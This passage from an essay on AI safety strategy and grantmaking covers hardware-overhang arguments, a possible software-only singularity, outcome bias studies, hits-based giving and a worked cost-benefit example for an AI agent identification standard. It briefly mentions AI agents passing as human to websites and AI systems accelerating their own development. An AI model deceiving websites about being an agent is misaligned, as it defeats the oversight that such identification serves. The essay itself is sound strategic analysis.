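| Developers start in year 7 | Year 7.2 | Year 7.3 | under 2 months |
| Developers start now, and their success makes the stock double every six months | Year 1.5 | Year 2.5 | 12 months |

If others would have started in year 5 anyway, an early start looks worthwhile. It brings the danger forward by half a year and adds 22 months in which people can study alarming AI and prepare. If nobody else would have started until year 7, gaining the same 22 months brings the danger forward by more than two years. In the last row, early success attracts money for chips, so the danger comes three years sooner than if others had started in year 5, and people gain only ten extra months to prepare.

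The argument therefore holds only if somebody else was about to exploit the overhang and early progress does not greatly increase the supply of chips. The extra months near the dangerous level must also be worth more than the earlier months lost, and people must use them. California's and New York's laws came after ChatGPT had made AI hard to ignore, so people have used some of the time. They might have used it better if AI had stayed at its 2023 level for longer.

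The assumption about chips looks weak now. AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and five technology companies now spend more on capital projects than the world invests in oil and gas production. Ngo adds that Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund, whose research director once worked at MIRI, has put $400 million into easing a bottleneck in chip production. He thinks people in the safety community tended to pick whichever ingredient of AI progress they wanted to speed up and assume that another would hold progress back. Different people had reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and public awareness, and eventually few ingredients were left to slow progress down.

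A defender replied that the chip boom would have happened whenever the race began, and would have gone even faster if the race had begun later. In the example, that would make the late starts more dangerous too. Nobody can check the defender's claim directly, because there has been only one boom.

#### If AI improves its own software

Some researchers now expect a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without new chips. Ngo doesn't expect this, but he points out that Christiano and others who once relied on overhang arguments now take the idea seriously. If the last stretch to dangerous AI depends mainly on software, using up spare hardware can't slow it down much, and the early progress has only made that stretch begin sooner.

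The defender disagreed, because AI researchers need chips to run their experiments. Developers reach the alarming level with 8 units of chips in the first row of the table and about 39 in the second. If the speed of software progress is proportional to the stock of chips, software would improve nearly five times as fast in the second case. An early start would still gain time, though perhaps weeks or months instead of two years.

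Another reader accepted this in principle but thought the timing had turned out badly. AI seems likely to start speeding up its own development within two or three years, when the supply of chips is growing fastest. If so, the early start led to the boom without using up the overhang first. Marks, who defended much of Christiano's other reasoning, agreed that the overhang arguments now look bad or half-baked.

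### Would it have happened anyway?

Nearly everyone in these cases believed that someone else would do the same work if they didn't. By 2022 this was true of chatbots in a narrow sense, because OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all had one. If any one of them had stopped, the public would probably have waited only a few more months. But people motivated by safety had helped build all three, and if they had all refused, the wait might have been years. Each person could correctly say that their own contribution made little difference, even if together they made a large one.

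The comparison that matters depends on who is choosing. An engineer with one job offer controls only one job, but a funder or careers adviser may influence hundreds of such decisions and should ask what happens if everybody follows the advice. Christiano and Amodei were in between, because other people took their choices as a sign of what a safety researcher could respectably do.

#### Work that a less careful rival would have skipped

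Marks thinks the situation could easily have been worse if companies with no interest in safety had built the same models a few years later. Current models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't. They write out much of their reasoning in words people can read, and they are of some use for research whose results are hard to check. He gives safety work part of the credit. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but thinks most of them were luck.

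One reader argued that commercially useful safety work is probably worse than useless. Companies would have done it eventually to please their customers, so doing it early just lets them build the next model sooner. It also takes researchers away from problems that no customer will notice until it is too late. Someone replied that a company may want to fix a problem long before the world is willing to stop and wait for a solution. Early work can therefore still help, because companies might otherwise continue with a bad solution.

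#### Was there a better option?

Another defence is that any group that cared about AI would have ended up with a similar record. Improving capabilities has been much easier than solving alignment, so people who work on both will make more progress on capabilities, however wisely they choose. Even warnings can speed AI up. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, whose venture fund then backed the company. Concern about DeepMind later helped inspire OpenAI.

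Some groups did try to avoid advancing capabilities. MIRI kept its research private by default for this reason. In early 2023 Alignment of Complex Systems, a research group in Prague, discussed several ways to make language models better at long tasks, including giving them space to write out their thoughts. It considered these obvious ways to increase capabilities, published nothing about them and went back to theory. Its founder, Jan Kulveit, says that it got almost no credit for this and, until recently, had trouble keeping staff and raising money. These examples show that restraint was possible, but not that it would have produced much alignment research or that many people would have accepted the consequences.

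If a project does more harm than good, doing nothing is better, so a critic doesn't need to find a brilliant alternative. Ngo tells researchers who can't find a good strategy to sit on a beach. One of his opponents answered that the alignment community's work has done more good than harm, so telling everyone to stop would be a mistake. They disagree about the net effect, and neither has a way to measure it. Ngo softened his view of RLHF when he learned that Yudkowsky had praised some of the work, and wrote that it might have been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

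Ngo suggests that people choose as if they were deciding for many others as well as themselves. He thinks anyone who did so would be much less likely to join a company they distrust in order to limit the harm it does. One reader reached the opposite conclusion by imagining that everyone worried about AI had stayed out of the field for 15 years. The reader argued that Google, Facebook and the universities would still have made progress, and the people in charge would have had little reason to listen to warnings from outsiders.

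A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff said that in 2018 the company advised researchers to tell anyone who asked about extinction risk that such alarm came from science fiction and that its AI would be safe by design. Researchers could speak more freely only after months of internal pressure. The arrival of more safety researchers helped, including Irving, who also persuaded DeepMind to build large language models.

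## Estimating the fit beforehand and judging it afterwards

Anyone who judges OpenAI's founders today knows about ChatGPT and the race that followed it, which the founders did not know about in 2015. Such judgments are open to *outcome bias*, the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out, even when the outcome is no evidence of how well the person chose.

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested for this bias in five experiments with students. In one case from the first experiment, chest pain had forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decided to operate. Students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when they read that the man survived and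 −0.05 when they read that he died, although the doctor had the same information in both versions.

| Experiment | Students | What they judged | Effect of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions, from −3 to 3 | 0.7 points higher |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5 points higher |
| 3 | 40 | Gambles for money, from −30 to 30 | 9.9 points higher |
| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions, and the doctor's future competence from 0 to 100 | 2.9 points higher for the decision, 3.4 for competence |
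| 5 | 111 | Whether to let another student bet on their behalf | More willing |

The third experiment used gambles, so hidden medical knowledge could not play a part. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. Students rated the choice to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They even rated the choice to take the safe $200 more highly when they learned that the gamble would have lost.

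In the fifth experiment, people read about a student who bet twice on drawing a red card, each time choosing between an ordinary deck and one whose mix of colours was unknown. In one version, the student drew red from the unknown deck and then switched to the ordinary one, although the red card was a reason to stay. In another, the student drew black from the unknown deck and then switched, which was sensible. Of the 29 people who read about the lucky student, 13 became more willing to let that student bet for them and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the unlucky but more sensible student, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

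The same bias appears in larger samples. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. On average, participants rated the doctor's decision 1.81 when the patient survived and 0.45 when he died. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from over 2,000 people, the successful operation had a death rate of 8%, while the fatal one had a death rate of only 2%. People still rated the riskier decision higher, at 1.66 compared with 0.88.

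Knowing that outcomes shouldn't count doesn't help much. Baron and Hershey interviewed eight students after the first experiment, and seven agreed that they should ignore the outcome. Those seven had shown the bias anyway, including some who were sure they hadn't.

Outcomes can still be fair evidence about a decision in two situations. If a judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad outcome is a clue that the decision-maker overlooked something. And if someone makes many similar decisions, the results gradually reveal the true odds. Outsiders who see a grant fail are usually in the first situation, because they haven't seen the funder's reasoning. They can rely less on the outcome if the funder wrote down its forecast before making the grant. Baron and Hershey suggest reviewing bad outcomes from the decision-maker's viewpoint at the time. A foundation could also have the old forecast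 graded by a colleague who doesn't yet know what happened.

### Hits-based giving and the missing failure rate

Outcome bias is especially unfair to funders who expect most of their grants to fail. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky set out Open Philanthropy's case for *hits-based giving*, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few enormous successes. He considered a $1 million grant that had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 early deaths, and would otherwise achieve nothing, as good as a $1 million grant that was certain to prevent 500. His examples of hits include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for farm research, which led to the Green Revolution in crop yields, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the early research behind the contraceptive pill.

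A funder with this philosophy can excuse any single failure, so critics reasonably want to know how often its grants fail. They can't work this out from a list of known failures. People talk about the 2022 chip rule, the Situational Awareness fund and Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI because something went wrong or they disagree about the result. A critic who finds ten bad grants doesn't know whether the funder made 12 or 1,000. The list will also leave out most of the grants that achieved nothing, since nobody has a reason to write about them.

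Lists of successes are no better. Karnofsky acknowledged that his examples might suffer from survivorship bias, though he thought they came from a fairly small pool of prominent philanthropists. *How many hits does hits-based giving get* proposes measuring the hit rate directly. This requires a long list that includes every grant a funder made in some period. If a tenth of a funder's grants are hits, there is a 12% chance that 20 grants will include none. If only one in 50 is a hit, the chance is 67%. Twenty failures should therefore make a critic suspicious, but they don't prove that the funder chooses badly.

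### Seven questions to answer before committing

Since results are slow and ambiguous, a funder has good reason to examine its own reasoning before it pays. The cases in which people were right about AI and still chose badly suggest seven questions:

1. **What exactly is the macro belief?** Write it with a date, a measure and a probability. "AI agents will be everywhere" can't turn out false.
2. **In what different ways could it come true?** List at least three that would lead to different worlds for the project.
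3. **How much good would the project do in each, and if the belief is false?** If the answer is the same everywhere, the project doesn't depend on the belief.
4. **Who has to act?** Name the people or companies, and ask what each would gain or lose.
5. **Who would do the work anyway?** Karnofsky was wary of grants that seemed to suit another funder. Either the other funder would soon have paid, or it had declined for a good reason.
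6. **Does the work speed up the trend?** Subtract any harm this causes from the benefit.
7. **What would make the funder stop?** Decide before anyone has a job or a reputation that depends on continuing.

Suppose a small nonprofit asks a foundation for $2 million to write an open standard for identifying AI agents online. An agent would present each website it visits with a digital certificate showing that it is an AI agent and who is responsible for it. The website could then restrict the agent, or find its owner if the agent did damage. All the figures in this example are invented.

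The foundation starts by estimating an 80% chance that AI agents will make at least a fifth of purchases on the 100 largest shopping websites by the end of 2029. It then splits that 80% among three forms the trend could take and multiplies the chances in each row, estimating each one as if the earlier events in the row had happened.

| By the end of 2029 | Chance | Net benefit if the standard succeeds | Chance that others adopt it | Chance that nobody else would supply one | Expected benefit |
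|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents from many companies use ordinary websites | 40% | $50 million | 40% | 20% | $1.6 million |
| A few large platforms run most agents | 20% | $10 million | 50% | 10% | $0.1 million |
| Most agents use people's own accounts and pass as human | 20% | $10 million | 10% | 50% | $0.1 million |
| Agents make less than a fifth of purchases | 20% | $2 million | 10% | 50% | $0.02 million |

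Almost all the benefit comes from the scenario in the first row. If a few platforms run most agents, those platforms already know whose agents they are running. If agents pass as human, the ones doing damage won't carry certificates, even if honest ones do.

Even in the first row, several groups have to act. Developers must issue certificates, and websites must check them and turn away paying customers whose agents don't have one. The foundation gives all of this a 40% chance. But if large numbers of agents start using ordinary websites, large companies will badly want a standard too, so the foundation sees only a 20% chance that nobody else would supply one.

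The $50 million already includes the answer to the sixth question. The foundation expects the standard to prevent $80 million of fraud and damage. But it also expects that websites that now block agents will admit more of them once agents can be identified, and that these additional agents will do $30 million of damage.

The total is $1.82 million, less than the grant costs. The foundation's next best project brings $2 of benefit for each dollar, so the standard would have to be worth at least $4 million to be the better choice. The foundation can then change one answer at a time to see which could make a difference:

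| Changed answer | Expected benefit |
|---|---|
| None | $1.82 million |
| Agents are certain to spread | $2.25 million |
| In the first row, the chance of adoption is 60% | $2.62 million |
| The standard attracts no extra agents | $2.78 million |
| If agents spread, they are certain to use ordinary websites | $3.22 million |
| In the first row, the chance that nobody else would supply a standard is 50% | $4.22 million |
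| The extra agents do $100 million of damage | −$0.42 million |

Only a higher chance that nobody else would write the standard would change the decision from no to yes. The foundation puts that chance at 20%, and it would have to be at least 47%. Even certainty that agents will spread wouldn't be nearly enough, so another month of forecasting AI's progress would be a poor use of the foundation's time.

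The funder would do better to call the large developers and ask what they are planning. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they have no plans, in which case there would be an 80% chance that nobody else supplies a standard. The grant would then be worth $6.62 million, or $2.62 million more than the alternative. A 10% chance of that gain is worth about $260,000, far more than the calls would cost.

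If the extra agents did $100 million of damage, as in the last row, the standard would cause more harm than it prevented. The foundation would then have a reason to refuse the grant if it learned that nobody else would write the standard, because it would be responsible for harm that otherwise wouldn't happen.

The foundation could also pay in stages. It might give $500,000 for a first draft, and pay the rest only if two of the five largest agent developers agreed in writing within nine months to test it. The overall chance of adoption in the table is 30%, so if the first stage perfectly revealed whether others would adopt the standard, the foundation would expect to spend $950,000 instead of $2 million. That money would do $1.9 million of good elsewhere, which is still slightly more than the grant would do.

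If the first stage also revealed whether a rival standard was coming, expected spending would drop to about $590,000 and the grant would clearly be worth making. No real test is that reliable, but even a rough one could improve a grant that looks like a poor choice when made as a single payment. The foundation should write down the conditions for stopping before it sends the first $500,000, because by the time a rival standard appears, the nonprofit will have staff and supporters who can find reasons to continue.

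### What funders do now

Many donors to AI governance don't know what their money has achieved. Future Matters, a nonprofit in Berlin, found that 13 of 22 large donors who earn money to give it away couldn't tell whether work on AI governance achieves anything. The 13 included four of the six donors who worked at leading AI companies. The sample is small, and Future Matters has an interest in how donors see the field, since Founders Pledge lists a $301,600 grant to it.

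The adviser Jack Lewars reports this finding in *AI governance work needs much better monitoring* (2026). He thinks donors are partly to blame because they don't ask the right questions in time. He recommends that donor and grantee agree on a few targets in writing before the donor gives any money. The grantee gives each target a probability, and both sides check the results once a year. This should take the grantee about half a day.

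The targets should be changes in the world, since a group can produce a great deal without changing anything. One group told a client of Lewars that it had made 20 policy recommendations. When pressed, it said that governments had fully or partly adopted only a fifth of them. Another group reported that someone it had placed in government had written a memo for the National Security Council on an AI safety decision. About a week before that report, the administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite.

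As an example of better practice, Lewars describes a plan that his firm made with a climate advocacy group in 2025. The group's targets included these:

| Target | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Protect a loan subsidy and other funding at the US Department of Energy | 25% |
| Keep tax credits for advanced geothermal and nuclear power until at least 2029 | 60% |
| Get the PROVE IT Act, on the emissions from making goods, through the House of Representatives | 20% |
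| Pass a bill from both parties to speed up building permits in the 119th Congress | 65% |

The four probabilities add up to 1.7, so a group that hit one or two of the targets would have done about as well as it expected. Stating probabilities also discourages overpromising and setting easy targets. Fundraisers can't promise a result that their colleagues give a 20% chance, and a group that gives every target a 95% chance has probably chosen easy ones.

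But these figures don't measure the group's counterfactual impact. If the permit bill had a 65% chance with the group's help and 63% without it, the group deserves little credit when the bill passes. A donor should ask for both numbers, though the second will be much less reliable. Lewars looks for other evidence, such as language in a law that clearly comes from a group's publications, or confirmation from congressional staff that the group had influence.

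Lewars has a commercial interest in this advice. He founded Ultra Philanthropy, which advises donors and draws up such plans, and he recommends that anyone who gives more than $1 million a year hire a specialist or a firm that employs one. But he also explains how donors can do the work themselves, and the basic method costs very little.

#### GiveWell's reviews of past grants

GiveWell, which researches and funds global health programmes, has begun to compare its forecasts with results. In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better Webinar Transcript* (2026), one of its staff admits that it hadn't always done this as well as it should have. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* describes four of these reviews:

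| Programme | Funding reviewed | What GiveWell found |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for parents in northern Nigeria who have their children vaccinated | $17 million | About twice as cost-effective as forecast; saved around 8,000 lives |
| Chlorine dispensers for drinking water | about $65 million | About a third as many users as forecast |
| Malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | one grant from 2023 | About as cost-effective as forecast |
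| Advice to Tanzania's government on treating childhood pneumonia | $13 million | Far more clinics stocked the medicine, but the effect of the advice is unclear |

The chlorine review shows why a funder shouldn't rely only on a grantee's own figures. The charity's routine checks suggested much higher chlorine use than a separate study in Kenya did, so GiveWell and the charity commissioned independent surveys in Uganda and Malawi. GiveWell then decided not to renew the funding. GiveWell also paid for a survey that helped it decide to continue another programme, as it discusses in *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact* (2026).

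The Tanzanian grants are the most similar to AI governance work because they paid for advice to a government. The share of clinics that stocked the medicine rose from about 48% to 90%, but the government was already working towards this. GiveWell looked for indirect evidence and found that stocks of the medicine had grown faster than stocks of medicines the grants didn't target. Someone reviewing an AI policy grant could similarly compare the provisions a group worked on with others in the same bill.

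GiveWell's results also suggest how large forecasting errors can be. Its staff had studies of similar programmes and could count children or households, but they underestimated one programme by a factor of two and overestimated the use of another by a factor of three. These four reviews aren't a random sample, and GiveWell chose the first ones partly because enough time had passed to see results. Still, a funder of AI policy has less evidence and should expect larger errors.

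#### Do AI safety funders need scoring rubrics?

In 2025 the head of a small advocacy group in Washington argued that the main AI safety funders relied too much on intuition. The advocate had spent five years running competitions for homelessness grants, in which a written rubric set out exactly how applicants could earn points. A housing programme could get up to eight points for providing the flats it had promised and up to three for getting its clients health insurance. Independent judges scored the criteria that couldn't be counted, and applicants could see the results.

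The critic found nothing like this at five large AI safety funders. Open Philanthropy published a list of considerations but weighed them "holistically". The Long-Term Future Fund scored each application between −5 and 5 and had a threshold for approval, but it didn't base the score on fixed factors. The critic argued that without written criteria, staff can favour familiar kinds of work and applicants can't plan for what funders want. The critic wanted funders to be free to overrule a score, as long as they explained why.

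This criticism came from someone whose group had just closed after these funders turned it down. That is a reason to be cautious about the claim that the funders chose badly, but not about the description of their methods. The critic published the rejection letters, which contained no scores and few reasons.

In reply, one grantmaker worried that applicants would try to maximize their points, for example by holding hundreds of useless meetings with congressional staff. The critic answered that a funder could also score the quality of meetings. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any working fund had formal criteria, but the critic had examples of foundations that did. Another manager once liked the idea of estimating how much each grant reduced the chance of catastrophe, but later decided that this was too hard to do properly. At least one large donor told the critic that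 it considers how much good a group's proposed laws would do and how close they have come to passing.

Staff time is another constraint. A grantmaker who recently left Coefficient Giving estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants, and had seen promising proposals rejected or delayed because nobody had time to study them. A rubric takes time to write, though it might save time later by discouraging unsuitable applications. The critic calculated that half a percent of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI governance would pay for two or more people to work on rubrics full time.

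A rubric that adds up points could also mislead a funder whose grants depend on a chain of conditions. Suppose a foundation scores four conditions out of ten. One project gets nine each for its team, timing and originality, but zero for the chance that any company will act on its work. Another gets six on all four. The first wins by 27 points to 24, although it can't achieve anything. Adding points works better for homelessness programmes, because a flat is useful even if its tenant has no health insurance. An AI safety funder would do better to multiply its estimates, or at least to reject any project that fails a necessary condition.

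### How much can such forecasts help?

The calculation for the agent standard looks more exact than it is. Its most important row multiplies four guesses. If each is typically wrong by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of 2^√4, or four. The $1.6 million in that row could easily be $0.4 million or $6.4 million. The foundation therefore shouldn't reject the grant because of the total alone. But the calculation is still useful because it raises the question of who else might write the standard, which the foundation can answer by telephone.

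Detailed expert forecasts can also do worse than cruder methods. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compares the two on the results of behavioural experiments, and its title states the main finding. Among other measures, it calculates bias as the average of the predicted effect minus the actual effect. A funder that has kept its forecasts could calculate this for its own staff, and could test whether their detailed estimates beat a simple rule, such as assuming that every project achieves a third of what the applicant hopes. If they don't, the funder should use the rule and keep the questions as a checklist.

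A more serious worry is that funders will drift towards whatever they can measure. The donor Ondrej Kubu describes a presentation that listed what $1 million could buy in different fields. The money could save 200 lives with malaria nets or help three million farmed animals, but for AI and other extreme risks the slide listed only the three or four research projects the money would fund. Kubu still gives to AI governance, but the comparison gave him a reason to consider moving some of his money to causes with clearer results.

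Karnofsky similarly feared that staff who knew they would have to justify a grant in public might avoid good ideas that were hard to explain, so Open Philanthropy had other people write the public version after it had approved the basic case. Research in psychology gives this fear some support. Lewis and Simmons (2019) found that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high. Raising a project's chance of success from 10% to 20% does as much good as raising it from 80% to 90%, but a funder's staff may put more effort into the second project because they expect to be able to point to a success.

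Probabilities can reduce this problem, because a target with a 25% chance of being met openly allows for failure. Lewars thinks that missing an ambitious target is usually more useful than hitting every easy one, and that donors can sensibly keep funding work that missed all its targets. But he treats a group's refusal to set clear targets as a serious warning sign. A group that persuades politicians in private may have a good reason to refuse, because claiming credit would lose it their trust. The donor could keep that group's targets confidential.

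Some people would rather make many varied bets quickly than try to choose well. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that small, new funders should start projects, decide fast and tolerate failure, so that larger funders will later have good organisations to expand. Suppose a foundation has $10 million for grants of $1 million each, and 10% of the projects it could fund would be hits. If it funds ten without much investigation, it can expect one hit. If it spends $2 million on investigation, it can fund only eight, so its hit rate has to rise by a quarter, to 12.5%, for it to expect the same result. Nobody has shown that AI safety funders can improve their selection by that much.

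Spreading the money doesn't increase the average benefit by itself, though, and it reduces risk only if the projects depend on different assumptions. A foundation can use the second and third questions to check whether they do. It might discover, for example, that all five of its grants for AI agents are useful only if agents visit ordinary websites.

The case for quick, varied bets is also weaker when projects can do harm. An investor in start-ups can lose only the money they put in, but a grant that speeds up a dangerous trend can do damage far greater than the size of the grant. Suppose 10% of a foundation's $1 million grants each do $30 million of good and 5% each do $40 million of harm. The average grant then does $3 million of good and $2 million of harm, for a net benefit of $1 million, which only just covers the grant. Avoiding half of the harmful grants would double that net benefit.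 To gain as much by funding more successes, the foundation would have to raise its hit rate from 10% to more than 13%. Even a funder who decides quickly about everything else should take time over the sixth question.
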